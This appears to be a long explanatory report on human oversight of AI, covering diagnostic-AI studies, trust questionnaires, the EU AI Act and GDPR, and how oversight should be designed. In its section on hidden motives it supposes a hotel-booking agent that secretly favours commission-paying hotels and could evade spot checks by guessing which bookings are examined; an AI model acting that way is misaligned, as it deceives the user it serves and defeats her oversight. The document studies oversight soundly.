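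In medical diagnosis, the gap between AI and physicians has become very large. Microsoft's AI system MAI-DxO works through a simulated case by asking for information, ordering tests and revising its diagnosis. In a study published in *Science* in October 2026, it identified the expected diagnosis in 83% of 304 complex cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). Physicians scored 36% with textbooks and online references, and 22% without them. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and physicians 47%. In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), an earlier report on the same set of complex cases, physicians with a median of 12 years' experience scored 20%.

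The study's scores show how hard oversight would be, though it didn't measure oversight itself because the physicians and the system worked separately. In 1,000 such cases, the system would get 170 wrong, while a physician who replaced its diagnosis with her own whenever they disagreed would get 640 wrong.

Suppose she is more selective and overrules 85 of the wrong diagnoses, or half of them. Overruling a wrong yes-or-no decision automatically corrects it, but a patient could have any of hundreds of diseases. If she finds the correct one 36% of the time, she fixes about 31 cases. She therefore does net harm if she also overrules more than 31 of the 830 correct diagnoses, or just under 4%. Her success rate would probably be lower than 36%, because the cases the system gets wrong are likely to be harder than average.

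The study tested individual physicians rather than specialist teams, and it used simulated cases, so it didn't measure whether patients would do better. Microsoft plans a study at a Boston hospital in which patients will use the system and researchers will compare its assessments with physicians' independent evaluations. That study will also compare the system and physicians working separately, unless the physicians can see and overrule the system's diagnoses.

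A physician can be a useful overseer even if the system is better at diagnosis. As with the mazes that were hard to solve but easy to check, she may be able to rule out an answer she could not have found. She can also order another test instead of substituting her own diagnosis. Like the screeners in Allegheny County, she may have information the system lacks, for instance that the patient stopped taking one of the drugs on his record a month ago.

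## Are the four dimensions separate, and can one make up for another?

People judge competence, benevolence and understandability at least partly separately, although their general impression of the system affects all three judgments. Nobody knows whether they judge directability separately, because the main questionnaires have almost no questions about it. Control over the system can make up for mistakes that a person can see, but it does little against hidden bias.

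If physicians distrust a diagnostic system because they doubt its accuracy, their hospital can show them the system's track record, but this will help much less if they distrust it because they can't follow its reasoning. The hospital can't tell from a single trust score which of these problems it has.

### From answers to factors

Researchers ask people how strongly they agree with several statements about each dimension. Madsen and Gregor's 2000 questionnaire, reprinted in *Supplementary Materials for “How to Study Trust in AI-Assisted Decision Making?”*, has five statements on each of five topics. For example, "The system performs reliably" is about reliability, and "It is easy to follow what the system does" is about understandability.

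Researchers first check whether people answer the statements on one topic consistently, usually with a measure called Cronbach's alpha. If a scale has k statements, and the answers correlate with each other at r on average, its standardised form is

alpha = kr ÷ (1 + (k − 1)r)

*Converging Measures and an Emergent Model* (Razin and Feigh, 2023) recommends an alpha above 0.7 for a new scale. Five statements with an average correlation of 0.3 give an alpha of 0.68, but 25 statements with the same average correlation give 0.91. A long questionnaire can therefore have a high alpha even if its statements are only loosely related.

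Factor analysis groups statements by how people's answers vary together. Imagine that 300 officials rate two statements about how accurate the benefit system is and two about how clear its reasons are. If the answers within each pair correlate at 0.7 and answers from different pairs at only 0.2, two underlying judgements, or factors, explain the pattern best. If all the correlations are about 0.7, one factor is enough, because officials who like the system agree with everything. (A real scale needs at least three statements per factor.)

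The four dimensions describe people's judgements of a system rather than the system itself. Officials with only a vague impression of the software may give it similar ratings for accuracy and clarity, even if it is very accurate and almost impossible to follow.

Wording can create factors too. The most widely used scale, by Jian, Bisantz and Drury (2000), has seven positive statements and five negative ones, such as "The system is deceptive". Later studies found that the two sets form separate factors. This could mean that distrust is more than a lack of trust, but Razin and Feigh point out that negative statements often cluster whatever they are about.

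A useful dimension should also predict what people do. When Razin and Feigh pooled earlier studies, general trust correlated at 0.63 with the intention to use a system, which accounts for about 40% of the variation in intention. This correlation doesn't show how people behave, though, and in Atkinson's survey the qualities people rated as important did not predict when they would delegate. Kohn, de Visser and colleagues (2021) complain in *Measurement of Trust in Automation* that researchers often confuse trust with the beliefs that lead to it or the behaviour that follows from it.

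### What the main questionnaires measure

Jian and colleagues built their scale from words that people associate with trust. They kept words with strong positive or negative associations and dropped more neutral ones, such as "competence" and "predictability". According to Razin and Feigh, the final statements follow the way participants grouped the words for trust between people, although the same participants grouped them differently for trust in machines.

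Later scales cover more topics. Körber's Trust in Automation scale (2018) includes statements about the intentions of a system's developers. Malle and Ullman's multi-dimensional measure (2021) covers whether a robot is reliable, capable, ethical and sincere. *Trust in automated systems as a multidimensional psychological construct* (Wischnewski, Beisemann and colleagues, 2024) presents TrustSix, a scale with 30 statements. In Schaefer's questionnaire (2013), people estimate how much of the time a robot will do each of 40 things. Robert Hoffman, the first author of the 2013 list of four dimensions, later led work on a short scale for explainable AI (systems that give reasons for their output).

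| Questionnaire | Competence | Benevolence | Understandability | Directability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jian and colleagues | Reliable, dependable | In part (deceptive, harmful) | None | None |
| Madsen and Gregor | Reliability, technical competence | None | Understandability | None |
| Körber | Reliability and competence | Developers' intentions | Understanding and predictability | None |
| Hoffman and colleagues | Reliable, efficient | None | In part (predictable) | None |
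| Malle and Ullman | Reliable, capable | In part (ethical, sincere) | Not separately | None |
| TrustSix | Performance | In part (integrity, lack of bias) | Transparency | None |
| Schaefer | Few errors, sensible decisions | In part (supportive, protects people) | In part (predictable, communicates clearly) | In part (follows directions) |

Even Hoffman's own scale covers only two of the four dimensions. The gap in the last column extends beyond these seven scales. The *Supplementary Materials* reprint the questionnaires by Jian, Madsen and Gregor, and Schaefer, along with shorter ones by Muir, Merritt and Chien. None of the 105 statements in these six questionnaires is about whether a person could stop the system, undo what it did or replace its decision. Schaefer's "Follow directions" and "Perform exactly as instructed" come closest, but a robot could score 100% on both and still be impossible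 to stop halfway through a task.

This leaves untested how directability fits into trust. Factor analysis can't find a factor that none of the statements are about, so the absence of directability from the results doesn't show that people ignore it. If a welfare office took away its officials' power to restart payments, these questionnaires could reflect the change only indirectly, through statements such as "I can trust the system". Researchers who want to study control have to add their own questions, as Yang and colleagues did when they compared TaskVM with a chat interface.

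Some researchers would say that control doesn't belong in a trust questionnaire, because Mayer and colleagues define trust without regard to it. Razin and Feigh similarly treat monitoring and perceived risk as influences on trust rather than parts of it. Sheridan's *Individual Differences in Attributes of Trust in Automation* (2019) links directability to how useful the automation is.

This disagreement is partly about words, but an experiment could settle the rest. Researchers could add five statements such as "I could stop the system before it did serious harm" to an existing questionnaire. If the answers formed their own factor, and adding that factor to the others improved the prediction of reliance, that would be good reason to treat directability as a separate judgement.

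### One impression or several judgements?

Razin and Feigh's review, published in *ACM Transactions on Human-Robot Interaction* in 2024, is the broadest comparison of these questionnaires. They identified 62 in use, about a quarter of which had no reported test of reliability or validity. Using the questionnaires with better evidence, they grouped the differently named factors into ten, such as familiarity, emotional response and intention to use.

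Three of the ten factors roughly match Hoffman's dimensions, but none of the ten is about control. Capability-based trust, which is close to competence, appeared in 76% of 25 tested questionnaires with several factors. Affective trust, the belief that the system will support one's goals, appeared in 60%. Razin and Feigh prefer this name to "benevolence", which they think suggests a kind and caring machine. The factor they call the shared mental model appeared in 48%. It covers understandability, ease of use and whether the system seems to understand what the person wants. Structural trust, the belief that the system will keep to norms and laws, appeared in 36% and is closer to integrity.

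They also compared their results with a 2011 review of questionnaires on trust between people. Capability and affective trust were the most common factors there too, but shared mental models were missing. This is further evidence that understandability came into the list from research on machines.

The factors overlap a good deal. In the pooled studies, affective trust correlated with capability-based trust at 0.66, so people who thought a system was on their side also tended to think it was good at its job. General trust correlated about as strongly with capability (0.47) as with structural trust (0.40) and affective trust (0.37), which suggests that trust involves much more than competence. But these figures are uncertain, because 15 of the 29 links that Razin and Feigh examined came from a single study, and most of those based on three or more studies varied widely between studies.

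Understandability and benevolence have sometimes merged into one factor. When Körber tested his scale, most of the statements about understanding and predicting the system grouped with those about the developers' intentions. Perhaps people who can follow a system assume that its makers have nothing to hide. That would be a mistake with the hotel agent, which can give a clear and true reason for a booking it made for the commission. But Körber's scale had only two statements about intentions, too few to form a stable factor, so the merger may be weak evidence of how people think.

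TrustSix gives a better test because each of its factors has five statements. Wischnewski and colleagues asked 883 people about imaginary systems that detect skin cancer, identify poisonous mushrooms or drive a car. They found one general trust factor and five specific ones: performance, integrity, lack of bias, transparency and vigilance. *Development and validation of the Trust in AI Scale (TAIS)*, which seems to describe the same questionnaire under a new name, reports that data from a second sample of 1,204 people confirmed the structure.

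The general factor accounted for 75% to 80% of the variation in people's total scores. This figure somewhat exaggerates the factor's importance, because adding up 30 answers tends to average out the specific judgements. An agency that only wants to rank systems by how much people trust them would still lose little by using a single overall score, but it would need the specific scores to find out what to fix.

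*Development and validation of a scale assessing perceived trustworthiness in large language models* reports a single factor for a newer eight-statement scale. However, a scale this short is unlikely to show several factors, even if people make several judgements.

People may also judge the dimensions more separately once they know a system. Cui, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Development of a Chinese Human-Automation Trust Scale*, tried to measure Lee and See's three kinds of information about automation: performance, process and purpose. They found all three when people rated systems they had used, but only two dimensions when people rated systems they had not. This makes sense, since someone who has never ridden in a self-driving car has little basis for distinguishing how well it drives from how it makes decisions. However, people rated phone navigation after using it and automated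 cars without having used them, so the kind of system may explain part of the result.

### What a total score assumes

Adding up answers treats the dimensions as substitutes. For example, someone filling in Jian's scale might give the top rating of 7 to all seven positive statements and to "The system is deceptive", and 1 to the other four negative statements. After the usual reversal of the negative items, her average is 6.5 out of 7, which indicates almost complete trust even though she is certain that the system deceives people.

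Few people would answer this way, but the example shows why a high average is weak evidence that nothing is seriously wrong. A high score on one dimension can raise the average without making up for a weakness on another in practice.

Sheridan argued that the importance of each quality depends entirely on the situation. A nuclear reactor's automatic shutdown has to drop the control rods instantly and without an operator, so reliability is critical and nearly everything else is irrelevant. No amount of clarity or control could make up for a shutdown that fails. Sheridan gave no data for this argument, but it is hard to dispute for events that are over before anyone can react.

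### Competence and vigilance

Competence can undermine directability. People who trust a system watch it less, as in the milk plant experiment, so they take longer to notice when it fails. Cui and colleagues also cite a 2016 study by Payre and colleagues that linked overtrust in an automated car to slower reactions when drivers had to take over in an emergency.

Trusting automation does not always lead people to monitor it less. In the 1993 experiment by Singh and colleagues, people with a more complacent attitude to automation detected more of its failures. Razin and Feigh also mention work on a questionnaire for air traffic controllers, which indicated that trust and monitoring are not opposites.

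A large survey gives similar evidence, at least for attitudes. Ding, Wu and Wang's *Beyond Risk Reduction* (2026) used face-to-face interviews with 10,294 adults across China between October 2024 and February 2025. People rated the competence, benevolence and integrity of automated technology in general, and how ready they were to trust it. They then rated the benefits of AI and its risks, including lost jobs, privacy violations and biased algorithms.

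People who thought automated technology was more competent expected more benefits from AI, but they did not see it as less risky. In the main analysis, the link between competence beliefs and perceived risk was close to zero (coefficient 0.02) and not significant. When Ding and colleagues repeated the analysis for the best-known and least-known AI products, people who believed more strongly in the technology's competence saw more risk. One explanation they offer is that a highly capable system can also do more damage and is harder to control.

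Benevolence was the only one of the four beliefs and attitudes that was clearly associated with lower perceived risk (−0.20). People who were generally more willing to trust automated technology saw more benefit but also slightly more risk. Ding and colleagues call this combination of openness and caution "vigilant trust".

These results fit the milk plant experiment better than they first appear to, because the survey measured concern about AI in society, while Muir and Moray recorded how closely operators watched a pump. Survey respondents didn't have to monitor anything. The shop owner could worry a lot about AI taking jobs and still stop checking her agent's payments after 50 correct ones.

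The survey also has weaknesses as a test of beliefs about competence. It measured them with one statement, "Automated technological systems are competent", because a second statement, about wariness, hardly correlated with it (0.13). The low correlation could mean that people can consider machines competent and still be wary of them, or that the negative wording confused some respondents. The main analysis left out more than a third of respondents, mostly because they had answered "do not know" to key questions, so it describes people with firmer opinions about AI. Because respondents answered only once, the survey can't show whether beliefs about competence change perceptions of risk.

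### Understanding before control

A person seems to need to understand a system before she can control it usefully. Support for this comes mostly from argument and from accidents such as the Lion Air crash, where the crew had to work out what was moving the stabilizer before they could choose the right switches. Yang and colleagues' experiment can't confirm it, because TaskVM gave people better controls and a clearer view of the agent at the same time.

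A person needs to understand more to correct a system than to stop it. To correct it, she has to know roughly what it got wrong, whereas to stop it she only has to see that something is wrong, which Knight Capital's staff saw early on. Even a stop button therefore depends on the simplest part of understandability, seeing what the system is doing.

A fairly simple experiment could test whether control is useless without understanding. Researchers would divide people who supervise an agent into four groups, give each group a clear display, a stop button, both or neither, and measure how much harm each group prevented. If control is useless without understanding, the button would help only the people who also had the display.

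### Mistakes and hidden motives

Experiments show that having control can make people more willing to use a system of doubtful competence, as it did with Dietvorst and colleagues' imperfect forecasting model. Whether control also makes up for the system's errors depends on how many of them a person catches.

The claim that control can't make up for hidden bad intent rests on argument. If a system works against someone without making obvious errors, she has nothing to notice. Say the traveller spends 50 nights a year in hotels and can cancel any booking free of charge. Twice a year the agent books the wrong town, and she cancels when she sees the confirmation. The agent also picks a 120-euro hotel over an equally good 100-euro one every time, which costs her 1,000 euros a year. She could cancel those bookings just as easily, but she doesn't because nothing looks wrong with them.

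The argument is weaker against controls that don't depend on her noticing anything. She could set a limit of 105 euros a night, which would hold whatever the agent's motives were. But it would protect her only from harms she has thought of, and it would sometimes leave her without a room in an expensive city.

She could also ask a friend to compare five of the 50 bookings, chosen at random, with every other hotel available. If the agent favours the commission every time, the friend will discover it with the first booking. If it does so in only five of the 50, the friend has about a 42% chance of picking at least one of them. The check would be even less useful if the agent could tell which bookings the friend would examine.

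The traveller can't control the agent here because its motive is hidden, not because the motive is bad. If she knew about the commission, she could switch agents or tell this one to ignore it. Many people who received Robodebt notices had the opposite problem. They could see that the debt was wrong but had no quick way to stop the agency from collecting it.

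## What does the law require a human to be able to do?

EU law will require that people who oversee certain AI systems can understand, overrule and stop them. For new systems, these duties begin in December 2027 at the earliest. A person the system decides about, like the mother whose benefit payment stopped, can in some cases contest the decision and have a human review it.

The overseer's powers come from the AI Act of 2024, which sets its strictest rules for "high-risk" systems. The mother's powers come mainly from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018.

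### Article 14, clause by clause

High-risk systems include those that public authorities use to grant or withdraw benefits and those that score people's creditworthiness. Under Article 14, the company that develops a high-risk system (the provider) must design it so that people can oversee it effectively. The consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 14* lists five things an overseer must be able to do.

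| Clause | What the overseer must be able to do | Dimension |
|---|---|---|
| 4(a) | Understand the system's capacities and limits, monitor it and detect anomalies | Understandability, mostly about competence |
| 4(b) | Remain aware of automation bias | None (it concerns calibration) |
| 4(c) | Interpret the output correctly | Understandability |
| 4(d) | Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Directability |
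| 4(e) | Intervene, or bring the system to a halt in a safe state | Directability |

Clause (a) could help the official whose system is right 95% of the time overall but only 70% of the time in unusual cases. Article 13 requires the provider's instructions to state the system's accuracy and, "when appropriate", its performance for specific groups. The official might not learn about the 70% figure unless the provider thinks it appropriate to report hourly workers separately.

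Clause (b) is the weakest of the five because it only requires that overseers can stay aware of a tendency to over-rely on the system, which is much easier than resisting that tendency. Training people about automation bias has had inconsistent effects. A provider could arguably comply by putting a warning on the screen.

Clause (c) is about interpreting the output correctly. An official who sees a risk score of 15 out of 20 needs to know whether it means a 75% chance of fraud or that three-quarters of claimants score lower. She can understand this without knowing why the claimant got that score.

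Clause (d) is broad because it applies "in any particular situation". But a provider can only supply the override function, and the official's employer decides whether she may use it. Article 26 therefore requires the deployer (the organisation using the system) to give overseers the necessary competence, training and authority. Reversing an output doesn't always undo its effects. If the official restores a payment after three weeks, the family may already have missed the rent.

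Clause (e) sets no time limit, although speed is part of what Hoffman and his co-authors meant by directability. A button that took an hour to stop a trading system would presumably fail the general requirement that oversight be effective, but the Act leaves technical standards, providers and courts to work out the required speed.

All five clauses concern what an overseer is able to do, so an official who approves every stopped payment for a year without opening a file doesn't show that the provider has broken Article 14. Only one part of the article requires people to act, and it covers remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. This requirement doesn't apply to policing, migration, border control or asylum where the law considers it disproportionate, and those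 are probably the fields where such systems matter most.

Many of the systems in earlier examples fall outside Article 14. Booking hotels and tidying an inbox are not on the Act's list of high-risk uses. The Act's definition of AI also excludes software that only carries out rules written by people, so a program that compares two income figures, or averages a year's income over 26 fortnights, would probably not count as AI, however much harm it did.

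### Where the Act deals with benevolence

None of the five clauses requires that an overseer be able to find out whose interests a system serves. Article 14 aims to reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, but the overseer is supposed to look for "anomalies, dysfunctions and unexpected performance". A system built to save money at claimants' expense, like Robodebt, may show none of these.

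Other parts of the Act come closer. Article 5 bans some practices, including manipulative techniques that cause significant harm and the exploitation of people's age, disability or poverty. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026), which amended the Act, added bans on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. These bans set a minimum, like Bradshaw and colleagues' idea of benevolence as freedom from malice. The hotel agent would almost certainly comply, since overpaying by 20 euros for a room is hardly significant harm. However, EU consumer law separately restricts hidden payments for a higher ranking.

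The Act also requires providers of high-risk systems to look for and correct bias, which can make a system serve some people worse than others. The 2026 regulation lets more organisations use sensitive data, such as ethnicity, for this purpose when strictly necessary. It gives the example of scoring tools that could keep certain groups from getting public services.

Article 27 is the nearest thing to a test of benevolence. Before first using a high-risk system, public authorities and some private deployers must assess its effect on fundamental rights. They have to describe who will be affected, what harm those people might suffer, how humans will oversee the system and how people can complain. A welfare agency would at least have to write down what happens to casual workers if the matching goes wrong. But the agency would be assessing its own project, perhaps after promising the savings to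 a finance ministry, and it wouldn't have to say who gains from the system's errors.

### When these duties apply

Article 14 was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the amending regulation came into force six days earlier and postponed it, mainly because the technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

| System | Article 14 applies from |
|---|---|
| New system for a listed high-risk use, such as benefits, credit, hiring or policing | 2 December 2027 |
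| New system that is high-risk because it is part of a regulated product, such as a medical device | 2 August 2028 |
| Existing system intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030, or earlier if its design changes significantly |
| Other existing system | Only if its design changes significantly |

"Existing" means that the system was on the market or in use before the relevant date in the first two rows. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, a provider that has lawfully sold one copy of a system by then can keep selling copies of the same design with no additional obligations. A bank could therefore use a 2027 credit-scoring system for many years without Article 14 applying. The exemption also gives providers a reason to put off redesigning a system, even when a redesign would make it easier to oversee.

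The regulation also weakened a duty that was already in force. Organisations used to have to ensure that staff who work with AI know enough about it. As White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains, they now only have to take measures to support the development of that knowledge. Overseers need this knowledge for clauses (a) and (c), so the change makes it a little more likely that an overseer will be able to override a system but not know when to do so.

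### Article 22 of the GDPR

The mother's form of directability, the power to contest the decision, works more slowly than a stop button and through other people.

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation can still make such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if she explicitly consents, or if EU or national law authorises it. In the first two cases, she can obtain human intervention, give her point of view and contest the decision. In the third, which is the most likely for benefits, the authorising law must contain suitable safeguards, but Article 22 doesn't list them.

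The word "solely" causes most of the difficulty. If an official really considers the mother's file before confirming the stop, Article 22 doesn't protect her, even if the official is wrong. If the official just clicks "confirm", regulators would generally treat the decision as solely automated. The mother usually can't tell which happened.

Article 86 of the AI Act may close part of this gap. It gives people a right to an explanation of the system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. *EU AI Act Article 86*, a guide for deployers from agentliability-eu.pages.dev, notes that the article covers decisions in which a human took part. But it applies only to high-risk systems, and it gives the mother a reason for the decision, not a way to reverse it. It is also unclear how far she can use it yet, because the 2026 regulation postponed the rules that determine which systems are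 high-risk, though not Article 86 itself.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changing Article 22 so that a company could treat automation as necessary for a contract even where a human could have made the decision. On a strict reading of the current text, a bank whose staff could assess a loan application has trouble arguing that it needs software to do so, and the proposal would remove that obstacle.

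The member states dropped the change from their first compromise draft, according to *The Digital Omnibus* by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups that had campaigned against the change. The member states settled their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, as the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced. The European Parliament expects to settle its own position in February 2027, according to KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026). Any part of the text can change before the two agree, and until then the current Article 22 applies.

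### Two rulings on credit scores

The EU Court of Justice has read Article 22 broadly. In SCHUFA (case C-634/21, December 2023), a lender had turned down a loan applicant after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. The applicant asked how SCHUFA had calculated the score. SCHUFA explained its method only in general terms, called the details a trade secret, and argued that only the lender made decisions.

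The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the applicant would be left without an explanation, because the duty to give one would fall only on the lender, which doesn't have the information SCHUFA holds. The court also read Article 22 as a prohibition, so organisations have to comply even if nobody complains.

This makes it harder to avoid Article 22 by putting a person at the end of the process. If a clerk signs every refusal but almost never departs from the score, the score is effectively the decision. The court gave no figure for "strongly", though, and a bank could escape the test by having its clerks overrule the score more often. That might well make the decisions worse, as overruling did for most of the bail judges.

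In the second case, an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a contract costing 10 euros a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, and the customer asked for an explanation. Article 15 of the GDPR gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions. In Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22, February 2025), the court held that the company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, clearly enough for the customer to understand and challenge the decision. Handing over a complex formula is not enough. If the company claims a trade secret, it must give the information to the authority or court, which weighs both sides' interests.

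The court suggested that it might be enough to tell the customer how different data would have changed the result, for example "you would have passed if our records had shown no missed payment in March". This kind of explanation helps someone contest a decision, because she can check her bank statement for March. It is less useful if the data are right and the rule is unfair. A person refused because of her postcode would learn that another postcode would have helped, but not whether postcodes predict missed payments.

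### Meaningful human involvement in UK law

The UK kept Article 22 when it left the EU, then replaced it through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. The old rule prohibited significant automated decisions apart from the three exceptions, whereas the new one generally permits them, with tighter limits on those that use sensitive data such as health records. An organisation that makes a significant automated decision must tell the person affected about it and let them comment on it, obtain human intervention and contest it.

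The Act defines a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. A clerk only clicking "confirm" should not count as meaningful involvement. Anyone judging whether involvement was meaningful must consider how far the decision relied on profiling, but the Act doesn't specify how long the clerk must spend, what she must see or how often she should disagree. Ministers can make regulations about which kinds of involvement count.

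The change moves protection for the person refused a loan from before the decision to after it. That may be a reasonable trade if automated decisions are more accurate and easy to challenge, but it is a bad one if few people challenge them.

Under the UK rule, as under Article 22, the person affected by a decision loses these particular rights once a human is meaningfully involved in making it, although she may have others, such as an appeal to a tribunal. So an organisation can avoid the duty to let people contest automated decisions by adding a reviewer, even if the reviewer catches no errors.

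### A right that few people use

People may seldom use a right to contest a decision, as an example from American health insurance shows. Medicare Advantage plans, which are private and mostly cover people over 65, often require approval before a treatment. KFF, a health research organisation, reported in *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 50 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2023* (2025) that insurers fully or partly denied 3.2 million requests in 2023. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.7% of the denials, and 81.7% of those appeals succeeded at least in part.

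That works out at about 370,000 appeals and 300,000 changed decisions, while about 2.8 million denials went unchallenged. We can't assume that four-fifths of the unchallenged denials were wrong too, because people with strong cases are more likely to appeal, and some appeals succeed only because the doctor sends a missing document. But if even one in ten was wrong, that would be about 280,000 wrong denials, nearly as many as were changed on appeal.

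The figures include decisions made by people as well as those made with software, so they are evidence about appeals rather than automation. They are still relevant because patients have a legal right to appeal, a good chance of winning and a lot at stake. Many are ill, and some probably don't know they can appeal or assume it would be pointless. A claimant who has just lost her income is in a similar position.

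Low appeal rates also weaken the incentive to avoid errors. Suppose an insurer wrongly refuses 100 treatments that cost $1,000 each. If 12 patients appeal and all of them win, the insurer pays $12,000 and keeps $88,000. In the same situation, an agency that looked only at its appeals would find 12 of its 100 mistakes.

### Green's objection to oversight rules

Ben Green argued in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) that requiring human oversight can make matters worse. Of the 41 policies he examined from around the world, some restricted decisions made without any human, some emphasised that officials could overrule the algorithm, and others required meaningful human involvement.

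He starts from evidence, such as that on bail judges and automation bias, that people can't reliably do what these policies expect of them. If so, the policies don't protect anyone very well. They also make it easier to adopt a flawed or controversial algorithm, because an agency can answer every objection by pointing to the human who has the final say.

In State v. Loomis (2016), a man challenged the use of a commercial risk score at his sentencing, partly because the company kept its method secret. Wisconsin's supreme court allowed judges to use such scores as long as the score didn't determine the sentence. The court thus accepted a secret method because judges kept their discretion, although a judge who can't see how a score works is poorly placed to know when to disregard it.

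Green also argued that oversight rules shift blame. Suppose the official receives 200 stopped payments a day and needs 30 minutes to check each file properly, so a day's files would take 100 hours. She approves most of the stops without reading the files, and when a family loses its payment and is evicted, her name is in the log. The agency that set her workload and the company that built the system can both say that a human made the decision. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", because that person absorbs the blame as the front of a car absorbs the force of a crash.

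*Keeping an Eye on AI*, which aims to make oversight work, accepts much of this. It warns that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of control by making people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do so. *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, a forum post, applies the objection to Article 14 and argues that there is no evidence that such oversight works. That claim is too strong, since the child welfare screeners in Allegheny County caught many of the faulty scores and the best tenth of bail judges improved on the algorithm.

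### Replies to Green

The AI Act doesn't depend on human oversight alone. Providers must also manage risks, test accuracy and check their data, and Article 14 is aimed particularly at the risks that remain after all this. But providers of most listed high-risk systems assess their own compliance, so these other safeguards may be weaker than they look.

Another reply is that people need a human for reasons other than accuracy. The mother may want someone to hear that her hours changed in January and to answer for the result. Green's argument doesn't really conflict with this. He objects to using the human as a reason to trust the algorithm, and an agency can give claimants someone to talk to without claiming they will catch the software's mistakes.

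Green proposes shifting the burden of proof to institutions. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to show that using one is appropriate for the decision and produce evidence that its planned oversight will work. The public could then review and reject the case before the system went into use. Article 27 of the AI Act, by comparison, requires a public authority to describe its oversight measures but not to show that they work.

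The proposal has difficulties. Officials who know they are in a trial may be more careful than they will be two years later, and a small town can't run a study for every program it buys. Agencies don't have to prove that their existing human decisions are good, so a strict test for algorithms alone could keep worse human decisions in place. Public review also depends on honest information, which even the Australian Cabinet lacked when it approved Robodebt.

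These are reasons to ask for more evidence when a system could do more harm, rather than to ask for none. The agency can find out whether oversight works much more easily than the official or the mother can, since it controls the workload, holds the records and can delay the launch. At present, an agency that never checks can still comply with the law, and the official and the mother suffer most of the harm if oversight fails.

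## How should human oversight be designed to serve all four dimensions?

Human oversight works best when an organisation sorts a system's actions by whether anyone can undo them, sets limits that the system can't remove, and saves its overseers' time for cases where they have information the system lacks. A person asked to briefly check every decision often has too little time to find the errors, although this approach is simpler to organise and easier to defend in public.

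Suppose a benefits agency runs a system that flags 400 payments a day for suspension, and four reviewers have six hours each to check the flags. That gives them 3.6 minutes per flag, which is enough time to read a summary but not to compare several months of payslips with a tax record.

### What an overseer needs

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* proposes that an overseer is effective if she meets four conditions. She needs causal power, the ability to change what the system does or what happens as a result. She needs epistemic access, enough knowledge to recognise a risk and choose an action that reduces it. She needs self-control to decide on that action and carry it out, which she may fail to do if she is exhausted or the work is so dull that her mind wanders. Finally, she needs fitting intentions, which means she wants to reduce the risk.

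| Condition | Closest dimension | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | Directability | Includes power over the system's effects as well as the system |
| Epistemic access | Understandability | Includes knowledge of the law and of the people affected |
| Self-control | None | Concerns the overseer |
| Fitting intentions | Benevolence | Concerns the overseer's goodwill, not the system's |

Self-control and fitting intentions are qualities of the overseer, so a system could do well on all four dimensions while the person watching it is too tired to pay attention. The conditions leave out the system's competence, which determines how many errors the overseer has to catch.

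According to the same paper, someone who has causal power, epistemic access and self-control is morally responsible for reducing the risk. This is a fairly good test of whether an agency can blame a reviewer. If she had 3.6 minutes and no payslips, she couldn't have known that the flag was wrong, so her name in the log doesn't make her responsible for it.

The conditions also indicate what to check when oversight fails. For example, according to the paper, Article 14 of the AI Act mentions a system's output but not its input. In a benefits office, an out-of-date tax record may cause more errors than anything in the software, so reviewers need to see how old the record is.

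Well-meant rules can weaken oversight. If reviewers have to write a report only when they overrule the system, they may leave errors in place to avoid justifying themselves. The agency could ask for one line of explanation whichever way they decide. A reviewer with a savings target has a conflict of interest, since every payment she restores makes the target harder to meet. The agency should give that target to somebody else or drop it.

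### Who watches the cases, and who watches the pattern

When a reviewer restores one family's payment, the same problem can still affect the next family. *Keeping an Eye on AI* therefore describes oversight at three levels. In real-time oversight, a person corrects or stops individual outputs before they do harm. In systemic oversight, someone looks at many outputs together and changes the system, the task or the way people work. In compliance oversight, someone enforces legal and contractual duties. All three belong to an "oversight layer", which surrounds a "task layer" of the job, the AI system, its users and their organisation. One person can have a role in both layers, such as a radiologist who uses a diagnostic tool and also corrects it.

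In an example from the paper, a company uses AI to score recorded job interviews. The system transcribes each applicant's answers and rates the applicant from 0 to 100. Poor sound makes the transcripts less accurate, especially for applicants whose first language isn't English, and that can lower their scores.

A hiring manager sees a warning when a transcript is likely to contain many errors, and can ignore the score and judge the applicant herself. A technician compares scores across groups of applicants, and a compliance officer decides whether a reported problem is unfair treatment. Either of them can switch off the scoring. If the hiring manager were the only overseer, she might disregard wrong scores for individual applicants without ever discovering that the system marks down a whole group.

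Writing out the roles in this way showed that two overseers might each leave a problem to the other, which is useful to learn before the system goes into use. But the researchers tried the method on only four cases, which they filled in themselves, so there is little evidence yet that it reduces harm. Their template also has no entry for who gains from the system's errors, so an agency like the one behind Robodebt could complete it without mentioning the savings it had promised.

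The paper distinguishes three aims of oversight, each more demanding than the one before. In handover, a person takes over when the system fails or reaches its limits. In error detection, she finds and overrides bad outputs. In synergy, she also leaves good outputs alone, and ideally she and the system do better together than either would alone.

An agency should probably not expect people and AI together to outperform the better of the two alone, since on average such combinations have done worse. The benefits agency mainly needs human review to detect errors. It also needs its reviewers to stay able to assess claims without the system, because they may one day have to, and they will lose that skill if they only ever approve or reject flags.

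### What each party must observe, predict and direct

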